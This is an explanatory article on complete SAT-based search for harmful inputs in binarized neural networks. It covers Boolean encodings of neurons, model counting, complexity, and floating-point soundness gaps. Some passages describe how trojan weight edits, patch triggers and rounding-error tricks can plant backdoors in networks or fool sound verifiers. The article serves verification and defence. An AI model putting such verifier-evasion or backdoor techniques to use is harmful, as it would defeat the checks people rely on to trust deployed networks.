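# Complete search for harmful inputs in neural networks compiled to Boolean logic

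## What a complete search would decide

Complete search for harmful inputs uses logic to check neural networks in which every value is a bit, a 0 or a 1. One can write such a network exactly as a formula in Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, and join it to a second formula for the *forbidden behaviour*, a condition on the network's inputs and outputs that should never hold. A program called a SAT solver then either finds a *harmful input*, a complete input on which the forbidden behaviour occurs, or proves that none exists. A related program, a model counter, estimates how many harmful inputs there are.

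The idea dates from 2017 and 2018. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) gave what they describe as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) independently developed another encoding at about the same time. Both groups worked with small image classifiers, and most of the evidence since then comes from similar networks or from small classifiers of tabular data.

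The usual alternative is *red-teaming*, in which people or automated attacks try inputs and check the outputs. A 30-bit network input has about 1.07 billion possible values. If exactly one of them is harmful, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Real networks take far more than 30 bits. With 1,000 binary inputs, as Cheng and colleagues note, a naive check must cover 2^1000 configurations, a number with 302 digits. A good automated attack does much better than random guessing, but if it finds nothing, a harmful input may still exist.

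### A formula small enough to solve by hand

A *Boolean circuit* is a network of logic gates that computes output bits from input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. SAT solvers mostly take their formulas in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each clause being an OR of variables or negated variables. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, begin their history of the field with this one:

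F = (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

Here ∨ is OR, ∧ is AND and ¬ is NOT. F is also a circuit, with three input bits and one output bit. Suppose the output is 1 exactly when some tiny network misbehaves on those three bits. There are only eight inputs, so a table of F's outputs can show every input on which the network misbehaves.

| x₁ x₂ x₃ | F | First clause that fails |
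| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 0 | 0 | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ |

The *satisfiability problem*, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a formula true. F is satisfiable, since 110 makes it true. *Model counting*, or #SAT, is the problem of counting the assignments that make a formula true, and F has four. Requiring CNF is only a small restriction, because a standard procedure, the Tseitin transformation, efficiently turns any formula into CNF without changing whether it is satisfiable.

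The solver returns UNSAT when no assignment satisfies the formula. It can reach this result without building a full truth table. For example, suppose we add the clauses (¬x₂) and (¬x₃) to F, which restrict the search to inputs where both bits are 0. The clause (x₂ ∨ x₃) is then false whatever x₁ is, so the solver doesn't need to try either value of x₁. Such deductions save almost nothing with three variables, but a search over hundreds of variables would be infeasible without them.

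### Four questions about one circuit

One can put several different questions to the same circuit, and they differ a good deal in difficulty and in use.

- Is there a harmful input? For F, yes. This is SAT.
- What are all of them? For F: 001, 010, 011 and 110.
- How many are there? Four, or half of all inputs. This is #SAT.
- Is there a *trigger pattern*, a fixed setting of part of the input that causes the forbidden behaviour whatever the rest of the input is? For F, yes. Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 is enough, and so is x₁ = 0 with x₃ = 1, or x₂ = 1 with x₃ = 0. No single bit is enough.

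With a full list of harmful inputs, one could answer the other three questions, but the list can be too long to write out. For example, a trigger pattern that fixes 20 of 100 input bits matches 2^80 inputs, all of them harmful. The question about patterns is meaningful only if the pattern must be short or must lie in the part of the input an attacker can write, because any single harmful input is itself a pattern with every bit fixed.

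Even if one harmful input is bad enough, counting them can reveal differences between networks that an existence query misses. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) argues that some misclassified inputs are to be expected because training is a statistical process. It gives the example of a three-bit network and an attacker who wants every input with x₃ = 1 to land in class 0. In the original network, only one of the four such inputs does, 001. One attempted attack changes weights in three of the hidden neurons but leaves all eight outputs unchanged. Another sets a single weight to zero, and 011 then lands in class 0 as well. An existence query returns "yes" for all three networks, but the counts of one, one and two show that only the second attack brought the attacker closer to the goal.

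In the security literature, a "trojan trigger" only has to work often. In the same example, setting x₃ = 1 is a trigger in that loose sense, but it is not a trigger pattern as defined above, because 101 and 111 still go to class 1 even after the successful attack. Setting both x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1 is a trigger pattern in that network.

Checking a proposed pattern takes one SAT query, which fixes the pattern's bits and searches for a setting of the rest that avoids the behaviour. If no such setting exists (UNSAT), the pattern holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, uses this kind of check to decide whether part of an input is enough to determine the prediction. Finding a pattern that nobody has proposed is harder, at least in theory.

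### Hard in the worst case

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes". #P is the corresponding class of counting problems, where the answer is the number of such pieces of evidence. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for every SAT formula would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Cheng and colleagues proved that even for neural networks of bits, deciding whether a network has a harmful input is NP-complete. Baluta and colleagues proved that counting the harmful inputs of such a network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P.

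Counting solutions is probably much harder than deciding whether one exists. For an OR of ANDs, deciding is trivial, because any AND that does not contradict itself gives a solution. But Leslie Valiant showed that counting the solutions of such a formula exactly is #P-complete, the same as for CNF, as Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi recount in *Approximate Model Counting*. In practice, people therefore use an approximate count that is within a factor 1+ε of the true number with probability at least 1−δ, where the user picks ε and δ.

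These results all concern the worst formulas of a given size, so they leave open how long a solver will take on a particular formula. Nordström (2013) notes in *Proof Complexity and Practical Hardness of SAT* that solvers handle real-world instances with millions of variables but still cannot solve some tiny formulas.

Cheng and colleagues found that changing one number in a question could greatly change how long the solver took. Their network read 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and had three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They searched for any input that would push two of the output scores above a threshold at once, so that the network would be confident of two different digits in one image. With the threshold at 18%, the solver found such an input in a little over two minutes. At 90%, it proved in about two minutes that none exists. At 60%, it ran for 90 minutes without an answer,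 although the network and the 2^784 possible inputs were the same. With a more compact version of the formula, the solver found an input at 60% in just under eleven minutes, but on a larger traffic-sign network it couldn't settle the 60% question with either version. Cheng and colleagues guess that formulas close to the border between satisfiable and unsatisfiable are the hard ones. That seems plausible, but a handful of runs can't establish it.

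### Sound, complete, and over which region

A method is *sound* if it never declares a region free of harmful inputs when the region contains one. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it finds a harmful input whenever the region contains one. A gradient attack, which changes an input step by step towards a wrong answer, is incomplete because it can miss a harmful input. Bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the layers, is sound but also incomplete, because the ranges it computes are wider than the true ones and it sometimes has to return "unknown". In theory, a SAT solver working on an exact formula is both sound and complete.

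Definitions of completeness vary slightly. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines it in terms of proof, requiring that the solver never return "unknown" or report a false violation. The two definitions are equivalent for a method that always stops with either a genuine harmful input or a valid proof. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete method to produce one of these results in finite time, which may still be too long to be practical.

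*SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier that is sound on paper can still give false assurances because of a bug, and that such a bug is hard to catch when no attack finds a counterexample. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that tools in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly produced incorrect conclusions, and they found a bug in their own solver while building a system to check its proofs. Their remedy is a *certificate*, a record of the solver's reasoning that a separate program can check. Only an UNSAT verdict really needs one, because anyone can check a harmful input by running the network on it.

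Searches also differ in the region they cover. A *local query* searches near one given input, for instance over all images that differ from a particular photograph by a small amount per pixel, while a *global query* searches every allowed input. The double-digit search above was global, and so is checking whether two networks agree on all inputs, which Narodytska and colleagues also encoded. Even a local query can cover many inputs. About 2.4 trillion images differ from a given black-and-white image of 784 pixels in exactly five pixels.

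A search is complete only for a stated region and a stated formula. For example, the toy formula F has no solutions where x₂ and x₃ are both 0, but four elsewhere. Narodytska and colleagues tested a real network on 200 correctly classified images of digits on photographic backgrounds. For each image, they checked whether changing every pixel by at most ε grey levels could make the network misclassify it. Their plain SAT method proved 138 images safe at ε = 1, but only 20 at ε = 3 and 3 at ε = 5. Part of the drop comes from the time limit of five minutes per image, which left 9 images undecided at ε = 1 and 93 at ε = 3, but the larger radius also made more images vulnerable. The solver found a harmful change for 87 images at ε = 3, while only the 62 images not proved safe at ε = 1 could have had one there. At least 25 images proved safe at ε = 1 therefore had a harmful input at ε = 3.

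The wording of the formula can mislead in the same way. If the formula defines the forbidden behaviour in the digit network as "two scores above 90%", a proof that it never happens can be valid even though some input produces two scores of 60%. A global query also covers all 2^784 bit patterns, most of which look like static. The harmful input that a solver returns need not resemble anything the network would ever receive in use, and a plain count gives static the same weight as digits.

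### Networks made of bits

Most of this work concerns *binarized neural networks* (BNNs), in which the weights are +1 or −1 (sometimes also 0) and each neuron outputs a single bit. The neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs one value if the total is at least zero and the other otherwise.

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) designed the networks in *Binarized Neural Networks* to run on low-power devices, not to make verification easier. A one-bit weight takes a thirty-second of the memory of the usual 32-bit number. Multiplication needs very little hardware, because the product of two values that are each +1 or −1 is +1 exactly when they agree, which a single logic gate can test. On one kind of programmable chip, a 32-bit multiplier uses about 200 of the chip's basic units, compared with one for the gate. Their digit classifier ran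 seven times faster with code written for bits than with an unoptimised baseline, with no loss of accuracy.

The loss of accuracy was modest on the easy datasets of the time. Their better BNN made 0.96% errors on handwritten digits, against 0.94% for a conventional network in the same comparison. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at 10.15% against 7.62% for the best conventional result they listed. Training still needs real-valued weights, which the procedure adjusts in small steps and rounds to +1 or −1 whenever it runs the network.

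Networks compiled to Boolean logic suit a SAT solver because each neuron amounts to a statement of the form "at least *k* of these bits are 1", which translates into clauses without approximation. They also use no floating-point arithmetic, which removes a real source of verification errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) builds networks that provably mislead sound verifiers by exploiting the gap between the full-precision network that a verifier analyses and the version that actually runs.

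The networks are small, though. The largest network in Baluta and colleagues' counting experiments had 51,410 parameters, and they allowed up to 24 hours per formula. In 2025, Yang and colleagues wrote that existing solver-based methods could still handle only "toy-sized" networks, with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

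## How a network and a forbidden behaviour become one formula

A query for a SAT solver joins three parts with AND. The first describes the network, the second limits which inputs the search covers, and the third states the forbidden behaviour. The first part takes the most work because even a binarized network contains real numbers, such as biases and scaling factors, which a Boolean formula cannot contain. Narodytska and colleagues were able to remove them because a neuron with binary inputs and binary weights can only produce a few different totals.

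### One neuron as a count

For inputs x and weights w, a neuron in a BNN first computes

z = α · (w·x + b − μ) / σ + γ

and then outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Here w·x is the sum of the inputs times their weights, and b is a constant called the bias. The other numbers belong to *batch normalization*, a step that keeps the totals in a convenient range during training. The mean and standard deviation of the neuron's total over the training data are μ and σ, while α is a scale and γ a shift. Once training is over, everything except x is a constant.

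If α is positive, z ≥ 0 exactly when w·x ≥ T, where T = μ − b − σγ/α. Each of the n products in w·x is +1 or −1. If m of them are +1, they add up to m − (n − m) = 2m − n, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when m ≥ (n + T)/2. Since m is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up changes nothing. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least k of the products are +1, where

k = ⌈(n + T)/2⌉

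and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The ±1 inputs and outputs become bits, with −1 written as 0. The product of a weight and an input is +1 if the weight is +1 and the bit is 1, or if the weight is −1 and the bit is 0. The neuron therefore counts how many terms are true, using xⱼ where the weight is +1 and ¬xⱼ where it is −1. The condition that at least k of these terms are true is a *cardinality constraint*. It is *reified* when another bit, here the neuron's output, records whether it holds.

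Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, all with weight +1. Its bias is −2.0, its scale 0.8, its shift 2.0, its mean −0.37 and its standard deviation 1. The threshold is T = −0.37 + 2.0 − 2.0/0.8 = −0.87, so k = ⌈(3 − 0.87)/2⌉ = ⌈1.065⌉ = 2. The neuron outputs 1 when at least two of its three input bits are 1. Computing z directly for every possible total gives the same answer:

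| Input bits equal to 1 | w·x | z | Output bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | −1.704 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.104 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.496 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.096 | 1 |

Two networks with different parameters can compile to the same formula. For example, with the other numbers unchanged, any bias from −3.87 up to (but not including) −1.87 also gives "at least 2 of 3".

If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so "at least" becomes "at most" and one rounds down. If α is zero, the output is a constant that depends only on the sign of γ. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses neurons that output 0 or 1 from the start and also allows weights of 0, which drop an input from the count. This simplifies the encoding and lets it represent the border of zeros that image networks often add around a picture, which has no natural code when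 every value must be +1 or −1.

### The three-input network and its altered copy

The neuron above is the first of five hidden neurons in the small network f that the attacker in the previous section tried to corrupt. Each of the other four outputs 1 when at least one input bit is 1, and the output neuron outputs 1 only when all five hidden bits are 1. Six reified constraints describe the whole network:

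- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 ⇔ v₁
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1 ⇔ v₂, and the same for v₃, v₄ and v₅
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅ ≥ 5 ⇔ y

Whenever v₁ is 1, the other four hidden bits are 1 as well, so y always equals v₁. The first attempted attack fixed only v₂, v₃ and v₄ at 1, so it had no effect.

The second attack produces a network f₂, in which x₂ no longer counts towards v₁. The first constraint becomes x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 ⇔ v₁, and everything else stays the same. The table starts with the four inputs with x₃ = 1, which the attacker wants assigned to class 0.

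| Input x₁x₂x₃ | Output of f | Output of f₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 |

In f₂ the input 011 joins 001 in class 0, so the attacker's count rises from one to two. (The table printed by Baluta and colleagues has f(110) = 0, which must be a slip, because 110 contains two 1s. It doesn't affect the count, since x₃ is 0 there.)

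The attack edits the constraint and keeps its bound at 2. If the attacker instead set the same weight to zero in the ±1 network and left the bias alone, only two products would remain and k would fall to ⌈(2 − 0.87)/2⌉ = 1. The network would then output 1 whenever x₁ or x₃ is 1, and the attacker's count would drop from one to zero. To get f₂, the attacker would also have to lower the bias, for instance from −2 to −3. The bound depends on all of the neuron's parameters, so anyone who edits a network has to recompute it.

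### Turning counts into clauses

Each cardinality constraint still needs one more translation, into clauses. For "at least 2 of 3" one can write the clauses by hand:

(¬v ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬v ∨ x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬v ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (v ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (v ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (v ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The first three clauses rule out v = 1 when two of the inputs are 0, and the last three force v = 1 when two of them are 1. In general, this direct method needs as many clauses as there are ways to choose k things from n + 1, which is 6 for the example and about 2 × 10²⁹ for a neuron with 100 inputs and a bound of 50.

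The Tseitin transformation avoids this problem by introducing helper variables for intermediate results. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, it adds a new variable g and three clauses, (¬g ∨ a), (¬g ∨ b) and (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), which together make g equal to a ∧ b. Later clauses can then use g in place of a ∧ b. The formula grows with the number of gates in the circuit that does the counting, so the remaining task is to choose a good circuit.

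Narodytska and colleagues used a *sequential counter*, which keeps a running total. Let c(i, j) be a helper variable that is true when at least j of the first i bits are 1. Writing lᵢ for the i-th bit, the rule is

c(i, j) ⇔ (lᵢ ∧ c(i−1, j−1)) ∨ c(i−1, j)

In words, the first i bits contain at least j ones if the first i − 1 bits already did, or if those bits contained j − 1 ones and bit i is 1. The last entry, c(n, k), is the neuron's output. For the input 101 and k = 2, the pair (c(i, 1), c(i, 2)) is (1, 0) after the first and second bits and (1, 1) after the third, so the neuron outputs 1.

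Baluta and colleagues used *cardinality networks*, which sort the bits so that the 1s come first. These networks are built from comparators, each of which takes two bits and outputs their OR followed by their AND. Enough comparators in the right arrangement can sort any number of bits, and the k-th sorted bit is 1 exactly when the input has at least k ones. The altered constraint in f₂, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2, needs only one comparator, whose second output is 1 exactly when the constraint holds.

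There are other circuits too, and their sizes grow at different rates:

| Encoding of "at least k of n" | How it counts | Growth in size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct listing | Clauses for every relevant subset of the bits | Ways to choose k from n + 1 |
| Binary decision diagram | Branches on one bit at a time | n² |
| Sequential counter | Keeps a running total | n · k |
| Cardinality network | Sorts the bits | n · log² k |
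| Adder network | Adds in binary, then compares with k | n |

The difference between the middle rows matters in the first layer of an image network. A neuron whose threshold T is near zero has a bound of about n/2. With 784 binary pixels, that bound is about 392, and a sequential counter needs about 307,000 helper variables and 1.2 million clauses for that single neuron. A layer of 100 such neurons needs about 31 million helper variables. For a cardinality network, n · log² k is roughly 58,000 per neuron, ignoring constant factors.

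But a smaller formula isn't always quicker to solve. Jia and Rinard ran the same SAT solver with both encodings on 40 images of handwritten digits. On a small network with the shared-weight layers common in image recognition, the mean solving time was 0.034 seconds with cardinality networks and 0.060 with sequential counters. On a larger network, it was 0.388 seconds with cardinality networks and 0.242 with sequential counters. They point out that the bounds in their networks are low, which makes the growth rates a poor guide. For bounds between 4 and 16, log² k is larger than k. Some solvers avoid the choice by handling cardinality constraints directly, without clauses. Counting harmful inputs needs an encoding that preserves the number of solutions.

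Baluta and colleagues treat the log² k factor as a constant, so the formula's total size is proportional to the number of weights, plus a term for the output layer. Their program wrote each formula in under a minute.

### The output layer and inputs with many values

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one, an operation called *argmax*. The scores include real-valued biases, so the formula again has to avoid computing them. Narodytska and colleagues add one bit for each ordered pair of classes, which records whether class i scores at least as high as class j. Both scores are sums over the same hidden bits, so a hidden bit cancels out if the two classes give it the same weight. Comparing the scores then requires only the bits with opposite weights, which makes each comparison another reified cardinality constraint. The network predicts class i when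 the bits comparing i with every other class are all true.

The paper's example has two hidden bits. Class 1 has weights +1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, and class 2 has weights −1 and +1 and a bias of 0.2. Class 1 scores higher only if at least two of the two values x₁ and ¬x₂ are 1, which means x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Comparing every ordered pair of classes takes 90 comparisons for ten classes, and this number grows with the square of the number of classes. A search for misclassified inputs needs only nine of them, one between the correct class and each other class.

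The construction assumes that no two scores are equal. With integer weights and simple biases, ties can happen, and the formula must follow the same tie-breaking rule as the program that runs the network. Otherwise the formula's results will differ from the program's on exactly those inputs.

Inputs often have more than two values as well. A grey pixel, for example, typically has 256 levels. Jia and Rinard write such inputs in a *thermometer code*, where every bit is worth the same, so the first layer still only has to count. Ordinary binary notation would not allow this, because its eight bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. If a pixel can take any whole value from 3 to 6, they write it as 3 + t₁ + t₂ + t₃, where each t is a bit. Clauses of the form tᵢ ∨ ¬tⱼ for i < j force the 1s to come first, so 3 is 000, 4 is 100, 5 is 110 and 6 is 111. Without those clauses, 4 and 5 would each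 have three codes, and the solver would search the same images repeatedly.

Each pixel needs one input bit for every brightness level above the lowest, so a search over all 784-pixel images with 256 levels would need 199,920 bits. Jia and Rinard reduce this number by having the network round its inputs to coarse steps. For digits, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, they chose a step of 0.61, which leaves three levels. This step is slightly more than twice the largest change they allow per pixel, so within the searched region each pixel can take at most two of the levels and needs at most one unknown bit. The proof remains exact because the rounding is part of the network. They report that a few different step sizes made no noticeable difference to accuracy, but digits are already nearly black and white. For small colour photographs they used a much finer step, about 0.064.

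### Forbidden behaviours as formulas

Once the network is encoded as a formula, many questions from the security and fairness literature need only a short extra formula. The table gives four of them, with their solutions in the three-input example. The symbol ⊕ means "differs from", and a prime marks a second input or a second output.

| Forbidden behaviour | Formula added to the network | In the example |
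| --- | --- | --- |
| The class changes within r flipped bits of a given input x⁰ | Σⱼ (xⱼ ⊕ x⁰ⱼ) ≤ r, and y ≠ y⁰ | For x⁰ = 111 and r = 1: none in f; 011 and 110 in f₂ |
| An input carrying a patch p goes to the attacker's class t | xⱼ = pⱼ for every j in the patch, and y = t | For x₃ = 1 and class 0: 001 in f; 001 and 011 in f₂ |
| The verdict changes when only a protected attribute changes | xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j, the attribute has two stated values, and y ≠ y′ | For attribute x₂: 001 against 011 and 100 against 110 in f; none in f₂ |
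| Two networks disagree | y = f(x), y′ = g(x), and y ≠ y′ | For f and f₂: 011 and 110 |

The first formula is easy to encode because x⁰ is known. xⱼ ⊕ x⁰ⱼ is xⱼ where x⁰ⱼ is 0 and ¬xⱼ where it is 1, so the limit on flipped bits is one more cardinality constraint. For grey images, Narodytska and colleagues instead limit the change to each pixel and require the result to be a valid image. Their definition of an error also differs slightly from that of Baluta and colleagues, who compare the new output with the network's own output on the original input. Narodytska and colleagues compare it with the true label, so if the network already misclassifies the original, their version returns the original unchanged as a harmful input.

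Baluta and colleagues' patch formula has a solution for every input on which the attack works. To test whether the patch is a trigger pattern, one replaces y = t with y ≠ t and checks whether the new formula is UNSAT.

The fairness formula contains two copies of the network, one for each version of the person's record. Baluta and colleagues count the pairs whose verdict stays the same, whereas the forbidden case here is a pair whose verdict changes. They also give variants for a verdict that rises or falls, for example when a change of recorded gender raises a recommended salary. In the example, f₂ is perfectly fair with respect to x₂ because the attack removed x₂ from the only constraint that mattered. That edit made the network worse by one formula and better by another, so a result for one forbidden behaviour is not evidence about the others.

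Comparing two networks is useful after someone has compressed or altered one. If the formula is UNSAT, the two networks agree on every valid input. Narodytska and colleagues also suggest using the comparison to check whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating, can affect the prediction. They describe another formula for finding a single disturbance that causes errors on at least a chosen fraction of a set of images. This formula needs one copy of the network for each image, so its size grows with the set.

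Researchers use these behaviours in large part because all of them can be defined precisely in terms of bits. Someone has to write the formula before the search begins, and there is no agreed formula for many things people want to forbid, such as harmful text.

### Networks that are only partly binary

The encoding works only if every value between layers is a bit. Many practical binarized networks keep some layers in ordinary arithmetic to improve accuracy, and these networks have no readily available SAT formula. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which extends SAT with statements about numbers, such as linear inequalities.

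Their solver represents each sign function as a pair of variables, one for the real number going in and one for the ±1 coming out. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, ignoring whether each output matches the sign of its input. In one small example, the input to a sign function is 1 but the output is initially −1, so the solver changes the output to +1. This breaks the equation for the final score, so the solver changes the score from −2 to 2, which satisfies all the constraints. If such repairs don't determine whether a solution exists, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the sign positive and one with it negative, and searches both.

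Splitting every sign function would create exponentially many cases, so the solver also computes bounds that rule some of them out. In another small example, two sign outputs add up to the final score. Simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only −2 for the score. A linear approximation that accounts for both signs depending on the same input raises the bound to −8/9, which excludes the case where both signs are −1.

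Amir and colleagues tested a network with a mix of binary and ordinary layers that classified only 71% of small clothing images correctly. Of 300 searches for misclassified inputs near given images, 203 finished within the two-hour limit. The 138 proofs that no harmful input exists took about 9 seconds on average, while the 65 searches that found one took about 22 minutes. The network was tiny, with three filters in one layer and two in the next, so the result mainly shows that such a search is possible. The guarantee is also slightly weaker than for a Boolean formula. In the negative case, the solver requires the number to be below some small negative constant, and the search is proven complete only if this constant is small enough.

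Networks that use several bits per value are still Boolean circuits in principle, but their neurons do more than count. Multiplying a bit by a weight of ±1 needs at most a negation, whereas multiplying two unknown eight-bit numbers with the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates and 56 small adders, each of which adds clauses to the formula. Once training has fixed the weights, many of these gates disappear, but the additions remain. Narodytska and colleagues rejected a direct translation of integer arithmetic even for binarized networks, because the formula would be far too large.

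Theoretical results support this. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying multi-bit networks is PSPACE-hard when conditions on inputs and outputs can use the full language of bit-level arithmetic. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. The report's methods speed up such searches by several orders of magnitude, but the report concludes that putting the whole network into one large formula has limits.

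### A proof about a copy

One workaround is to train a binarized copy of an ordinary network and search the copy. If the search finds a harmful input, one can run the original on it to check whether the behaviour occurs there too. An UNSAT verdict shows only that the copy has no harmful inputs in the region. The original may still have some, because the copy may not match it on every input.

Good agreement on test data isn't enough to transfer the proof from the copy to the original network. The networks f and f₂ agree on six of eight inputs, and one of the two exceptions is the input the attacker gained. On 784 binary pixels, a copy that matched the original on 99.9% of all possible images would differ on about 2⁷⁷⁴ of them. Transferring the proof requires showing that the two networks agree throughout the region. This is the disagreement query from the table above, and it needs a formula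 for the original network, which the copy was supposed to avoid.

Even a copy of a network with the same weights can behave differently. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, translated networks from a verification competition into C programs and reran the harmful inputs that competitors had found for 208 queries. For two of the queries, none of the recorded inputs still caused a violation. They warn that the translation can also introduce new violations. The C programs had the same structure and parameters as the networks that the competition's verifiers analysed. They differed only in how a computer carries out the arithmetic, which is a far smaller change than binarizing a network.

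### Rounding errors and broken guarantees

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again because the exact result doesn't fit. Adding 1 twice still gives 2⁵³, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2⁵³ gives the correct 2⁵³ + 2. A network adds up thousands of products per layer, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders.

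Most verifiers for ordinary networks reason about exact real numbers but run in floating-point arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how to violate a complete verifier's guarantee on networks that classify digits and small colour photographs. They start with an image that the verifier has declared safe and darken it until the verifier only just declares it safe. They use the verifier to find the nearby image on which the network comes closest to an error, then add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors make the network choose the wrong class. They found such images for several standard ways of running the same network, each with its own rounding errors. The images show that the claim "no harmful input exists" was false for the programs that people would run. They don't show that the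 networks are generally fragile, because the method picks inputs that are already very close to a wrong answer.

An attacker who can also choose the network has more freedom. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* uses rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. This matters if someone accepts a network from an untrusted source because it passed verification.

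One could instead verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to whole networks. One program concerns the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.00000286. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest within 15 minutes. The tool with the most correct verdicts, 371, also gave 121 wrong ones. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC solved the most programs, 162. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

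For one group of these programs, Manino and colleagues took CNF formulas and built networks that compute them in floating-point arithmetic. ESBMC solved all the networks with five input variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. By contrast, a SAT solver would solve a formula with eight variables almost instantly, since it has only 256 assignments.

Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) describe a verifier that accounts for the order of additions and can bound the effect of backdoors hidden in floating-point rounding errors. The work was still awaiting publication.

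Binarized networks avoid most of this because counting bits gives the same result in any order, and Jia and Rinard name low-precision networks as one solution. But they are safe only if the deployed program actually counts bits. If it still computes z with a floating-point scale and shift, as in the formula at the start, a value very close to zero can round to the wrong side and flip the neuron's output. The closest value in the worked example is −0.104, which is too far from zero for rounding to matter. Storing the whole number k in the deployed network instead of the scale and shift removes the risk for every hidden neuron.

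## Searching for one harmful input or proving there is none

Modern SAT solvers typically search the finished formula using *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it.

### Learning from a contradiction

The three-input network f is small enough to follow the solver by hand. f puts the input 111 in class 1, and the query asks whether flipping at most one bit can change the class. Since f outputs 1 exactly when at least two input bits are 1, an output of 0 means that no two bits are both 1:

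(¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The limit of one flipped bit means that no two bits are both 0:

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

A harmful input would have to satisfy all six clauses. The solver proceeds as follows:

1. *Decide.* No clause settles a variable on its own, so the solver guesses x₁ = 1.
2. *Propagate.* The clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) can now be true only if x₂ = 0, and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) only if x₃ = 0.
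3. *Learn.* These values make (x₂ ∨ x₃) false. The solver traces the conflict back to the guess x₁ = 1 and adds the clause (¬x₁) to the formula.
4. *Backtrack.* The solver undoes the guess and everything that followed from it. The new clause gives x₁ = 0, so x₂ and x₃ must both be 1, which makes (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) false. No guess is left to undo, so the solver returns UNSAT.

Learning is more useful when there are many more variables. Suppose the three bits belonged to a larger image, and the solver guessed the values of 50 other pixels before reaching x₁. The conflict would not involve those pixels, so the learned clause would still be (¬x₁). The solver would undo all 50 guesses at once and keep x₁ = 0 for the rest of the search. A search that undid only its latest guess could reach the same conflict again for each of the 2⁵⁰ settings of the other pixels.

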